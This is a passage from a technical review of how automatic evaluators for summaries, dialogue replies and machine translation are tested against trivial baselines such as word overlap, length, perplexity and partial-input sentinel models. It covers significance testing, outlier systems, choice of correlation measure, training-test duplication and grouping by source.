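Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, used half the systems and inputs to compute 95% intervals for a question-answering evaluator's system-level correlation, then checked how often the intervals contained the correlation on the other half. On three datasets, the intervals contained it 58% to 70% of the time when the researchers resampled only inputs, and 82% to 98% when they resampled both inputs and systems. To test whether an evaluator and a baseline differ, the paper recommends a permutation test, which puts both sets of scores on the same scale and randomly swaps them between the two. In the paper's simulations, this test detected real differences more often than the bootstrap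 or the Williams test.

A nonsignificant difference does not show that the baseline matches the evaluator, because the dataset may be too small to detect a real difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to test for equivalence instead. Researchers set a margin, the smallest difference that would matter to them, and conclude equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) is free software that computes a confidence interval for the difference between two correlations that share a variable.

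With 300 independent outputs, the observed difference is zero for both pairs in the earlier table, but the 90% interval is roughly ±0.06 for the overlapping pair and ±0.11 for the separate pair. Only the overlapping pair is equivalent at a margin of 0.10, and neither is at 0.05. The overlapping pair would need about 450 outputs to show equivalence at the smaller margin.

The margin is better chosen before looking at the results, by deciding how much extra correlation would make the evaluator worth using. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect, but this is a poor rule here because a small test set would justify a wide margin and make a match easier to declare.

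Durmus and colleagues used a one-tailed bootstrap test, which can show that density beats FactCC but not that density equals DAE. Their description of density and DAE as similar therefore rests on the estimates, not on an equivalence test.

### Outlier systems and very poor outputs

One very bad system can make almost any measure look good. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, recomputed system-level Pearson correlations from WMT 2019 after removing systems with unusual human scores. For English–German, they removed two of 22 systems:

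| | All systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap with a reference) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM (trained, uses a reference) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 (reference-free) | 0.92 | −0.01 |

BLEU seems to correlate with human scores about as well as ESIM when every system is included, but removing the outliers widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.12. YiSi-2, which compares the translation with its source, loses its correlation entirely. A baseline may therefore match an evaluator only because both give broken systems low scores.

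Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores s alone:

$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}(|s - \text{median}(s)|)}$$

They remove systems with a z-score above 2.5 or below −2.5. Medians work better than means here because outliers barely affect medians. It is sensible to ignore the evaluator's scores at this step, since a system that people and the evaluator score very differently is evidence about the evaluator.

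Results without outliers should appear alongside the full results, because removing an outlier can hide a serious error. For English–Russian, removing one poor system that YiSi-2 had scored very highly raised the metric's correlation with human scores from −0.77 to 0.13. Correlations also become unreliable when too few systems remain. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 on the top four.

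Very poor single outputs have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues split Kendall's τ for captions into two parts:

$$\tau = w_{\text{det}}(2\,\text{AUC} - 1) + w_{\text{rank}}\,\tau_A$$

AUC (also called AUROC) here measures how well the evaluator separates captions with the lowest human rating from the rest. τ_A is Kendall's τ among the captions above the lowest rating. The weights on the two terms depend only on the dataset. On the Polaris test set, where 24% of samples have the lowest of five ratings, the weights are about 0.46 for the AUC term and 0.54 for τ_A. An AUC of 0.96, typical of recent evaluators, therefore contributes 0.42 to τ regardless of how well the evaluator ranks the better captions. Detecting the lowest-rated captions accounted for about 70% of the best evaluator's τ on this set.

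Excluding captions with the lowest rating can change which measure performs better. On three recent test sets, CLIP-S, a reference-free measure of similarity between image and caption, performed better than simple word overlap with reference captions over all samples, but worse once those captions were excluded.

### The choice of correlation measure

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 ways of correlating evaluator scores with human scores, pairing the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients with four ways of grouping the data: pooling all outputs, correlating within each input, correlating within each system, and averaging each system's scores before correlating. The choice of measure changed how the 32 evaluators ranked, and the grouping mattered more than the coefficient.

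Pooling all outputs and using Pearson's r separated evaluators most clearly and gave the most stable rankings, but it is not necessarily the fairest way to compare evaluators with baselines. In pooled data, a feature can correlate with human scores because some inputs are harder than others. Correlating within each input removes this effect.

Correlation coefficients can disagree even when scores are grouped the same way. Graham and Baldwin found two evaluators with the same Spearman correlation of 0.965 on Spanish–English systems, but Pearson correlations of 0.881 and 0.971. Coefficients also treat ties differently, which matters because an AI judge that rates from 1 to 5 gives many outputs the same score, while density almost never does. Researchers should choose a coefficient in advance and report at least one other, especially if the baseline beats the evaluator on only one of them.

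### Test items copied from training data

Outliers can make a baseline look as good as an evaluator. Duplicated data can make an evaluator look better than a baseline, because a trained evaluator, unlike a word count, can memorize human ratings.

Zhang and colleagues compared three collections of human-rated captions by matching the image pixels and caption text. The training set of one collection, Spica, contained 68.4% of the samples in the Polaris test set, nearly always with the same ratings. When they retrained Pearl, an evaluator built on Spica, without the duplicates, its τ on Polaris fell from 0.613 to 0.576.

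Removing training data can weaken an evaluator for other reasons, but Pearl's loss was larger on the duplicated samples. Training with the duplicates had raised τ by 0.064 on those samples but only 0.012 on images absent from its training data. The advantage on duplicated samples remained when a similar amount of comparable data was removed instead of the duplicates. It also grew with each pass through the training data, from 0.025 to 0.104. Another evaluator, DENEB, showed no significant gain from its duplicates, possibly because its training set stored each caption once, while Spica stored a duplicated caption 6.4 times on average.

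Memorized ratings also raise the partial correlation, since they contain information about the human scores that no surface feature has. An evaluator could therefore appear to add a lot to a baseline only because it had seen the ratings. Fitted baselines can benefit too, but by different amounts. The same Spica duplicates raised τ by 0.021 for a linear regression and by 0.084 for a three-layer neural network.

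Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking a trained evaluator only with a version that was not trained on any of the test samples. Under that rule, a linear regression on features from a pretrained image–text model matched or beat three trained evaluators, Pearl, DENEB and Polos, on all three recent test sets. This suggests that the more elaborate evaluators had learned little extra from the human ratings. The regression is not a trivial baseline, however, because its features carry information about meaning.

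## Overlap, perplexity and length against summary and dialogue evaluators

Durmus and colleagues ran this comparison on six trained evaluators from 2020 and 2021. FactCC and DAE judge whether a news summary is faithful to its article. DialogRPT, MAUDE and USL-H judge the quality of a chatbot's reply, and MNLI+Adv judges whether a reply is grounded, meaning supported by a supplied document. Developers then usually built evaluators by further training language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to prompted AI judges.

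### Faithfulness of news summaries

For summaries, the human scores came from *SummEval* (2020), by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues. Sixteen systems each summarized the same 100 articles from CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency, which is high if the article supports every statement in the summary.

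Density was already a strong baseline in Fabbri and colleagues' own results, where ranking systems by density gave a Kendall's τ of 0.65 with the experts' consistency ratings. Three neural evaluators that need no human-written reference did slightly worse, with SummaQA at 0.60, SUPERT at 0.59 and BLANC at 0.56. Length alone reached 0.43. With so few systems the small gaps could be chance, but none of the three evaluators clearly beat density, which measures copying. Fabbri and colleagues suggested that overlap measures did well because most of the systems copied heavily.

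Durmus and colleagues then tested FactCC and DAE, which had outperformed other faithfulness evaluators in an earlier comparison on single summaries. Density did about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC. Both evaluators' scores correlated more with density than with human judgments.

DAE has a correlation of 0.76 with density and 0.38 with human ratings. Noise in the ratings could explain this whole gap only if their reliability were as low as 0.25, since 0.38/√0.25 is 0.76. For FactCC, the reliability would have to be as low as 0.37. These are Spearman correlations, so the correction is approximate.

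The experts agreed much better than that, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). If this is the reliability of one expert, the average of three has a reliability of 0.88, and DAE's corrected correlation is 0.40. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because it comes from a second round, in which the experts could see each other's earlier scores. In the first round alpha was 0.41, which gives a reliability of 0.68 for the average and a corrected correlation of 0.46.

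Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) estimated reliability differently in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They fitted a statistical model to the scores of all eight raters and got 0.86. Like the agreement figures, this covers all four qualities together. Reliability for consistency alone could be lower, because most systems averaged close to the maximum of 5, leaving little real variation to detect. It would have to fall far below 0.86 to reach 0.25, though, so noise probably explains only part of DAE's gap.

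### Quality of chatbot replies

Of the three dialogue evaluators, DialogRPT predicts the feedback a comment would get on Reddit, such as replies and upvotes. MAUDE is trained to distinguish real replies from corrupted ones. USL-H scores three aspects of a reply separately and then combines the scores.

Durmus and colleagues tested all three on human-rated replies from PersonaChat, where speakers have assigned personas; TopicalChat, which covers eight broad topics; and DailyDialog, which covers everyday life. The baselines were the length of the reply, its perplexity under GPT-2, and a simple combination of the two. The evaluators' correlations were:

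| Evaluator | Dataset | Human scores | Perplexity | Length | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | PersonaChat | −0.033 | −0.017 | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| | TopicalChat | 0.117 | −0.011 | 0.272 | 0.276 |
| | DailyDialog | 0.025 | −0.182 | 0.359 | 0.270 |
| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.303 | 0.373 | −0.089 | 0.137 |
| | TopicalChat | 0.135 | 0.243 | −0.191 | −0.148 |
| | DailyDialog | −0.074 | −0.076 | 0.102 | 0.033 |
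| USL-H | PersonaChat | 0.496 | 0.092 | 0.506 | 0.469 |
| | TopicalChat | 0.318 | 0.037 | 0.359 | 0.355 |
| | DailyDialog | 0.094 | 0.048 | −0.208 | −0.236 |

On PersonaChat, USL-H predicted the human scores better than any other evaluator or baseline, although the combination of perplexity and length came close. On TopicalChat, neither perplexity nor length did well alone, but the combination significantly beat all three evaluators. On DailyDialog, perplexity did about as well as USL-H, but neither was of much use. USL-H's correlation with the human scores was only 0.094, even though its developers had reported good results on this dataset.

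Durmus and colleagues also point out that the evaluators correlate more with the baselines than with the human scores. For USL-H, this is weak evidence of reliance on surface features. On PersonaChat, its correlation was 0.506 with length and 0.496 with the human scores. Noise in the human scores would explain that gap if their reliability were 0.96, and most human ratings are less reliable than that. On TopicalChat, a reliability of 0.78 would be enough. Comparing the highest of each evaluator's three baseline correlations with a single human correlation also favours the baselines.

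USL-H probably measures something that length and perplexity miss. If the combination predicted the human scores on PersonaChat exactly as well as USL-H did, USL-H's partial correlation would still be 0.34, compared with about 0.15 for DAE after controlling for density. On TopicalChat, where the combination did better, USL-H's partial correlation would be 0.17 even if the combination's correlation with human scores were 0.50. A fixed preference for long replies also cannot explain USL-H's scores, since they correlate negatively with length on DailyDialog.

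DialogRPT looks worse. On TopicalChat and DailyDialog, it correlated much more with length than with the human scores, and its correlation with the human scores never exceeded 0.12. This may be partly because DialogRPT was trained to predict popularity on Reddit rather than the quality that the raters were judging.

### Grounding in a document

For groundedness, Durmus and colleagues used replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia passages, and measured coverage and density between the reply and the passage. Both baselines predicted human judgments significantly better than the two evaluators, USL-H and MNLI+Adv. USL-H's scores had a correlation of 0.298 with human judgments and 0.515 with density, and MNLI+Adv's had correlations of 0.373 and 0.514. The result for MNLI+Adv matters more because USL-H is meant to judge general quality, while MNLI+Adv's developers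 trained it for exactly this task.

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), whose work supplied both MNLI+Adv and the human judgments, ran a more informative test on about 12,000 replies in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. Annotators labelled each reply as fully supported by the document, not fully supported, or generic ("I don't know about that"). The researchers divided the replies into bands of low, medium and high density and compared the evaluators' scores within each band.

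A reply can copy from a document and still make claims the document doesn't support. One system's document mentioned Pokémon and, separately, named Ringo Starr and George Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*. The system replied that Starr had created Pokémon and Carlin had directed it.

On average, every scoring method scored unsupported replies with high density higher than supported replies with low density. This is expected of BLEU and other word-overlap measures, but it was also true of neural measures such as BERTScore and BLEURT. Q², a question-answering check, was a partial exception. Copying raised its scores too, but it still clearly separated supported from unsupported replies when density was low, so it must use some information that density doesn't capture.

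Entailment classifiers had a similar weakness. They were much better at recognizing supported replies that copied from the document, and usually worse at recognizing unsupported replies that did. Their training data may have contributed. For their own classifiers, Dziri and colleagues used human replies as supported examples only if at least a quarter of their words also appeared in the document. But they made many unsupported examples by changing names, verbs or word order in the document or reply, which keeps overlap high and should discourage a classifier from relying on it.

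Document length also affects how well the evaluators work. Wizard of Wikipedia passages average 27 words, compared with 215 and 271 for documents in the other two datasets that Dziri and colleagues used. On those longer documents, the neural measures gave supported and unsupported replies nearly the same scores. Durmus and colleagues' groundedness result comes from Wizard of Wikipedia, where the evaluators work best. It is unclear whether coverage and density would still outperform them on longer documents, since a long document matches more of a reply's words by chance.

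### Ranking summarization systems

Developers often use evaluators to choose between systems, so Durmus and colleagues also measured how often each evaluator ranked pairs of summarization systems in the same order as people did. They did this for all 16 systems and for an "abstractive and faithful" group, the systems with a human faithfulness score above 4.5 and a density below 30. Abstractive systems write their own sentences instead of copying them. Durmus and colleagues consider this group the most important because it included the best abstractive systems of the time.

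| | All systems | Abstractive and faithful group |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.01% | 40.45% |
| DAE | 80.39% | 37.88% |
| FactCC | 78.87% | 38.26% |
| Coverage | 56.54% | 26.60% |

Across all 120 pairs of systems, density leads DAE by less than one pair and FactCC by less than three, but both evaluators beat coverage by more than 20 points.

Systems in the abstractive and faithful group have fairly similar densities, so density cannot rank them well. If DAE and FactCC mostly track density, they should also rank these systems poorly, and they did. Durmus and colleagues take this as further evidence that the evaluators rely on word overlap.

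A measure with an accuracy below 50% orders more pairs wrongly than correctly. Taken at face value, DAE's accuracy in this group means that it tends to give the less faithful system the higher score. Without ties, Kendall's τ is twice the accuracy minus one, so DAE's τ here is −0.24. Reversing its ranking would raise its accuracy to 62%.

There are too few data to support that reading. By the averages Fabbri and colleagues published, eight systems meet both conditions, which gives only 28 pairs. DAE's accuracy corresponds to between 10 and 11 correct pairs, and a random ordering of eight systems gets 11 or fewer right 27% of the time. Coverage's accuracy corresponds to between 7 and 8 correct pairs. A random ordering gets 7 or fewer right 5% of the time, and 8 or fewer 9% of the time.

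The group's average human scores also span a narrow range, from 4.65 to 4.95, compared with 3.27 to 4.99 for all 16 systems. At least four of the eight lie between 4.90 and 4.95. Each average comes from 100 articles. If 5% of a system's summaries scored 3 and the rest scored 5, its average would be 4.90 with a standard error of about 0.04. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore unreliable, and even a perfect evaluator would disagree with the experts on some pairs. A narrow range normally pulls accuracy towards 50%, but with only 28 pairs, chance could easily push it below that.

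Density's accuracy in this group is unstable. It rises from 40% to 57%, with 16 of the 28 pairs in the right order, when calculated from each system's average density over a larger set of articles, as published by Fabbri and colleagues.

An evaluator can also reach high accuracy over all 16 systems just by telling three groups of systems apart. The experts rated five systems that copy heavily highest, with averages of 4.96 to 4.99, followed by the eight abstractive and faithful systems, and then three weak systems with averages of 3.27 to 4.25. An evaluator that recognized these groups but ordered the systems within each one at random would get 83% of the pairs right on average, slightly more than density, DAE or FactCC.

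The system-level results are therefore consistent with reliance on density, but also with evaluators that detect large differences in faithfulness and miss small ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires systems with similar density but clearly different faithfulness. *SummEval* contains a few, such as T5 and Bottom-Up, which both have an average density of about 13 but have faithfulness scores of 4.93 and 4.25. The abstractive and faithful group excludes such pairs because it includes only systems that score above 4.5. An evaluator that Durmus and colleagues trained to avoid using density reached 59.20% within the group, but this is also well within the range of chance.

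### Repeating the check on newer summaries

Gigant and colleagues repeated part of the check for the untrained relevance score that they built from word overlap. They correlated it with human ratings and surface features over single summaries in four datasets. The Spearman correlations were:

| Dataset | Human rating | Strongest surface feature |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.23 | 0.28 (coverage and length) |
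| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.45 | 0.43 (coverage) |
| GovReport (government reports) | 0.18 | −0.64 (compression ratio) |
| RoSE (news) | 0.15 | 0.26 (length) |

The human ratings measure relevance, except on RoSE, where people gave overall ratings without seeing a reference summary. The arXiv dataset was the only one where the score correlated more with human ratings than with any surface feature. A score built from overlap will inevitably correlate somewhat with coverage. Gigant and colleagues did not report how well the surface features predict the human ratings, so we cannot tell from their table whether the score beats a trivial baseline.

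The GovReport result shows how pooling can mislead. Among summaries of one document, ranking by compression ratio is the exact reverse of ranking by summary length, because the document's length is fixed. Yet the relevance score had a correlation of −0.64 with compression ratio and only −0.08 with length. The discrepancy must come from comparing summaries of different documents, and it suggests that summaries of long reports get low scores.

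Density may be a weaker baseline for summaries by newer models. *UniSumEval* (2024) found that summaries that copied less tended to be less faithful when they came from older models or open-weight language models, but not from proprietary ones. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries averaged 96.9% on faithfulness over nine domains, compared with 80.7% for Flan-T5, an older model. With so few errors to predict, almost any feature would correlate weakly with faithfulness, so the relationship might still exist but be hard to detect.

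Word overlap was still a strong baseline when *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested it on one-sentence hotel highlights that a language model had generated from descriptions and reviews. The human score for each of the 120 highlights was the share of about 20 annotators who found an error in it. Word overlap between highlight and description had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with this score.

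The best trained method, a recent entailment model based on ModernBERT, reached a correlation of 0.67. With 120 examples, the Williams test would not find the difference between this model and word overlap significant even if their scores correlated at 0.9. BERTScore reached 0.57, and an older entailment model reached only 0.08 because it rated nearly every highlight as either certainly supported or certainly unsupported. The researchers tried several versions of both the trained methods and word overlap, so the top figure for each is probably a little too high. They did not report how strongly the entailment model's scores correlate with word overlap, so it is unclear whether the two make the same mistakes.

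Schmidtová and colleagues view overlap more favourably than Durmus and colleagues do. They recommend it as an easily computed estimate of faithfulness when nothing better is available, but acknowledge that negation can easily make it wrong. Their recommendation may be reasonable for a company that monitors one product, where most errors introduce words missing from the description. Overlap would not help detect a highlight that says a hotel has no pool when the description says it has one.

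The researchers also asked three AI judges to mark errors in a separate set of highlights. GPT-4o marked far too many and o3-mini far too few. The judges were scored on how well their marked passages matched those of crowd workers, so this test did not compare them with word overlap. The crowd workers were also unreliable. Only 24% passed the attention checks, and in-house experts who reviewed a sample of the passages the workers had marked found no error in slightly over half.

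### AI judges on the same news summaries

*SummEval* is also a common test set for AI judges. In *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025) correlated surface features with relevance and coherence ratings from people and from four OpenAI models, including GPT-4. Word count, difficult words, entropy and perplexity were among the features that correlated most with the models' ratings. The strongest correlation was with conditional perplexity, which measures how improbable the summary is under a language model given the article. This feature uses the article, so it is not a trivial baseline.

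Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that GPT models rely heavily on such statistics, but their evidence doesn't show this, because conditional perplexity was also the feature that correlated most with human ratings. The models' scores and the human ratings may both reflect summary quality, and the paper reports no partial correlations that could help distinguish the two explanations. Its plain perplexity is also unusual because it is based on the frequencies of single words. Shuffling a summary's words would leave it unchanged, so it cannot measure fluency as GPT-2 perplexity partly does.

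*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) also studied overlap and AI judges, using over 94,000 comparisons between human and machine summaries. It measured overlap between the two summaries rather than with the source, which requires a human-written summary and so cannot serve as a baseline for a reference-free evaluator. The judges struggled even when the two summaries overlapped little.

Cong and colleagues tested 17 fairly small open-weight judges on *SummEval*. They fitted a model that predicts each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect being rated, then looked at where ratings departed from the predictions. The AI judges had the most trouble with consistency, where about 75% of summaries had larger departures than the judges' overall median, compared with 51% for the human raters.

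Surface features, including word frequencies, length, compression, and the number of digits and negations, could partly predict which ratings were easy for people but hard for the judges. This suggests that the judges' errors are related to surface features, but it does not show that the judges reward copying. The judges' ratings were less predictable on extractive summaries, which copy whole sentences, than on abstractive ones. If every judge had simply given copied text a high score, the opposite would be more likely.

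The choice of human raters also made a large difference. The correlation between the AI judges' and the human raters' estimates of summary quality was 0.37 with all judges and all eight raters, but 0.69 with only the larger judges and the three experts. Fabbri and colleagues had found almost no correlation between the experts' and the crowd workers' average scores. The result of comparing a judge with a trivial baseline on *SummEval* could therefore depend on whose ratings the researchers use.

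## Partial-input baselines in machine translation

Quality estimation, as reference-free scoring is called in machine translation, requires comparing a translation with its source. For example, the German sentence *Die Fabrik schließt im März* means "The factory will close in March". A model that receives only the translation cannot tell whether this or "The factory will expand in March" is correct, since both are fluent and plausible. A model that receives only the source gives both translations the same score.

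A model given only the source or only the translation can't judge adequacy, except when an error is visible in the translation itself. In Deutsch and colleagues' experiment, for example, the German for a hangover was translated as "one powerful cat", which a reader could suspect was wrong without seeing the German. If a one-sided model predicts human scores about as well as a model given both sentences, the full model has probably gained little from comparing them. Researchers borrowed this check from work on natural language inference, where classifiers often did well with half of their input missing.

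### Early quality-estimation datasets

In 2020, Sun, Guzmán and Specia, in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, ran the check on eight datasets from the 2018 and 2019 WMT competitions. The score to predict was HTER, the number of edits a professional translator made to correct the translation, relative to its length. A score of 0 means no edits and 1 means a complete rewrite. They trained multilingual BERT on both sentences, on the translation alone and on the source alone, and averaged the Pearson correlations over five training runs:

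| Test set | Correlation with both sentences | Share reached with translation only | Share reached with source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English 2018, statistical | 0.697 | 81.2% | 62.0% |
| English–Czech 2018, statistical | 0.609 | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| English–German 2018, statistical | 0.597 | 100.3% | 71.2% |
| English–German 2018, neural | 0.456 | 88.4% | 92.5% |
| English–Latvian 2018, statistical | 0.509 | 93.9% | 82.5% |
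| English–Latvian 2018, neural | 0.621 | 77.3% | 68.8% |
| English–German 2019, neural | 0.423 | 90.5% | 94.6% |
| English–Russian 2019, neural | 0.439 | 95.9% | 75.2% |

"Statistical" and "neural" refer to the kind of system that produced the translations. The translation-only model reached at least 90% of the full model's correlation on five of the eight test sets, and the source-only model did so on two.

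The full model's small advantage may not come from comparing the source with the translation. On the 2019 English–German set, the two one-sided models had correlations of about 0.38 and 0.40 with HTER. If their scores correlated with each other at 0.7, a weighted sum of the two would correlate with HTER at 0.425, slightly above the full model's 0.423. The full model could therefore have gained its advantage by combining a guess about fluency with a guess about difficulty.

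Some of the patterns were specific words and punctuation marks. The English–German data came from IT manuals and contained many sentences like "Click X to go to Y". About 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and 74% of those had an HTER below 0.1. Of the translations containing *klicken* ("click"), 83% did. A model could do well just by associating these words and marks with good translations. We can't easily tell how much this helped, because most translations in the 2019 data had an HTER below 0.1 anyway, and Sun and colleagues don't give the overall share for the combined data.

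They also found that the full model rarely predicted bad scores. On the 2019 English–German test set, 15.8% of translations had an HTER above 0.3, but the model predicted a value that high for only 2.3%. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because any well-calibrated model with a correlation of 0.42 makes predictions less than half as spread out as the true scores, whatever information it uses.

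The last test has a more serious problem because its correlations are undefined. Sun and colleagues paired translations with randomly chosen wrong sources, changed every HTER label to 1.0, and reported correlations between −0.036 and 0.047. They concluded that the models ignore adequacy. But Pearson's r divides by the standard deviation of the labels, which is zero when the labels are all the same. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that correctly predicts about 1 for every mismatched pair from one that predicts about 0.1.

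They don't explain how they calculated the correlation. The test set may also have contained correctly matched pairs, or they may have used different labels. If they used the original labels, a correlation near zero would suggest that the model did use the source, since a model that relied only on the translation would have kept its correlation when the source changed. Reporting how much the average prediction rose after shuffling would have been clearer. The one-sided models' results don't depend on this test.

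Sun and colleagues built a new dataset, MLQE, to address these problems. It has 10,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of six language pairs, including Sinhala–English and Nepali–English to get a wider range of translation quality. Several annotators rated each translation from 0 to 100 instead of counting edits. In one Chinese example, the translation had "statue" where the source had "figurehead". Correcting it takes one edit, so its HTER would be low, but the annotators gave it only 24 out of 100.

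*Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 2020 competition used open-domain text and direct ratings for these six language pairs and for Russian–English. When Sun and colleagues released the new data, they had not yet run the partial-input test on it.

### Sentinel metrics at WMT 2023

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti et al., 2024) introduced the sentinel metrics and added them to the WMT 2023 ranking of evaluators. The human scores in that ranking came from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error in a translation and its severity. A minor error usually lowers the score by 1 point and a major error by 5.

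Each sentinel receives only the candidate translation, the source or the reference. It encodes that text with XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual encoder, and a small neural network turns the result into a score. Perrella and colleagues trained the sentinels to minimize the squared difference between their scores and human scores, with one pass through direct ratings from 2017 to 2020 and then one pass through MQM scores.

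The candidate-only sentinel came tenth on single translations with an average of 0.626. COMET and BLEURT-20, two established trained evaluators that use a reference, both averaged 0.622. The average combines six results, two for each language pair:

| | Candidate-only sentinel | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, Pearson | 0.561 | 0.432 |
| English–German, accuracy | 0.562 | 0.574 |
| Hebrew–English, Pearson | 0.339 | 0.401 |
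| Hebrew–English, accuracy | 0.483 | 0.532 |
| Chinese–English, Pearson | 0.580 | 0.396 |
| Chinese–English, accuracy | 0.473 | 0.514 |

(The published averages are higher than the plain averages of these columns because they first convert Pearson's r to a scale from 0 to 1.)

COMET did better on four of the six. The sentinel's lead comes entirely from the Pearson correlations for English–German and Chinese–English. WMT computed Pearson's r over all translations at once. Accuracy compares only translations of the same source, and is the share of these pairs that the evaluator and the human raters put in the same order or both treat as tied.

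### Grouping translations by source

An invented example shows why this matters. Two systems translate an easy source and a hard one. A source-only model scores the sources, and a second evaluator judges which translation of each source is better but ignores difficulty:

| | Human score | Source-only model | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy source, system A | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| Easy source, system B | 90 | 90 | 70 |
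| Hard source, system A | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Hard source, system B | 55 | 50 | 70 |

Over all four translations, the source-only model has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the human scores, and the second evaluator has 0.14. Within each source, the second evaluator has a correlation of 1. The source-only model gives both translations of a source the same score, so it cannot distinguish them. Its correlation there is undefined, but WMT's software counts it as zero.

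Perrella and colleagues recomputed the 2023 correlations within each source and averaged them. For Chinese–English, the results included:

| Evaluator | All translations together | Within each source |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble (trained) | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM (prompted GPT-4) | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET (trained) | 0.396 | 0.364 |
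| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.119 | 0.208 |

The source-only sentinel ranked fourth without grouping, above COMET and GEMBA-MQM, but last with grouping. Grouping moved GEMBA-MQM from seventh to joint first, probably because it wasn't trained on WMT ratings and so had less opportunity to learn which sources tend to get low scores. The candidate-only sentinel's correlation fell to about that of BLEU.

Grouping by system instead does not solve the problem, because each system translates both easy and hard sources. The source-only sentinel's correlation was slightly higher with this grouping, at 0.561.

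Grouping by source also has drawbacks. Each correlation is computed from only one point per system, often about a dozen in all, so the individual values are noisy. As Perrella and colleagues acknowledge, the grouping doesn't test whether an evaluator can tell a good translation from a bad one when they come from different sources.

### Source difficulty as real information about quality

That ability matters to anyone who has to decide which translations a person should check before publication. Hard sources get worse translations on average, so an evaluator that estimates difficulty is using real information about absolute quality. Lavie and colleagues report that WMT used a source-only difficulty estimator to choose its 2025 test material, when the organizers wanted harder texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) also calls for harder texts in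 its subtitle, "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

However, an evaluator that relied on difficulty would score an excellent translation of a hard sentence too low and miss an error in an easy one. Perrella and colleagues suspected that the best trained evaluators do this to some extent. For Chinese–English, XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). The same was true of three other leading evaluators, with correlations of 0.690 to 0.736 with the sentinel and 0.625 to 0.647 with humans.

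Perrella and colleagues raise the objection that the sentinels resemble these evaluators. They are neural networks of the same general type, trained for the same objective on largely the same data, so they may have learned the same signs of a difficult sentence. This resemblance probably raises the correlation, but it cannot explain all of it, because the sentinel gives every translation of a source the same score. A correlation of 0.750 therefore means that at least 56% (0.750²) of the variance in XCOMET-Ensemble's scores is between sources, however similar the two models are.

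Some of that variance is legitimate, since true quality also differs between sources. Noise in the human scores also makes it less worrying that XCOMET-Ensemble correlates more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). The sentinel's own correlation with human scores was 0.540. If the sentinel and XCOMET-Ensemble were related only through true quality, the human scores would need a reliability of 0.650 × 0.540/0.750 = 0.47. That is low, but not implausible for one annotator's score of one translation.

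XCOMET-Ensemble also does much more than estimate difficulty. After controlling for the source-only sentinel, its partial correlation with human scores is 0.44, close to its average correlation within each source. The sentinel's partial correlation, controlling for XCOMET-Ensemble, is only 0.10. The evidence is therefore stronger against the 2023 ranking method, which rewarded a model that never received a translation, than against XCOMET-Ensemble. A more direct test of the evaluator would be to replace the source and measure how much the evaluator's score changes.

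### Length

Length is one feature of difficulty that a model can detect from the source or the translation alone. Perrella and colleagues plotted XCOMET-Ensemble's Chinese–English scores against the length of the translation. The metric almost never scored translations of over 400 characters above 0.9, although annotators had rated many of them as perfect or nearly perfect.

Longer translations also got lower human scores on average. This is partly because MQM adds up the penalties for every error, and a longer passage has more room for errors. An evaluator trained on these scores should generally predict a larger total penalty for a longer text, but it is biased if it does so even when the text has no errors.

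The plots are not enough to fully distinguish that bias from a general tendency to avoid extreme scores. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average score of translations it can't tell apart. If it often misses errors in long passages, it will rarely give a long passage a top score, even if it doesn't use length directly.

In all three language pairs, most evaluators trained to predict a score almost never gave long translations very high scores. BLEURT-20's scores for translations of over 1,000 characters mostly fell between 0.4 and 0.8. But GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, which mark errors and derive a score from them, gave their highest score to several translations of over 1,200 characters. This suggests the training method contributes to this bias against long translations. Perrella and colleagues think measuring the bias properly would require datasets built for the purpose.

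Grouping translations by source hides most of a length bias, because translations of the same text usually have similar lengths. The bias would matter more to someone who compares scores across documents or sets one quality threshold for all translations.

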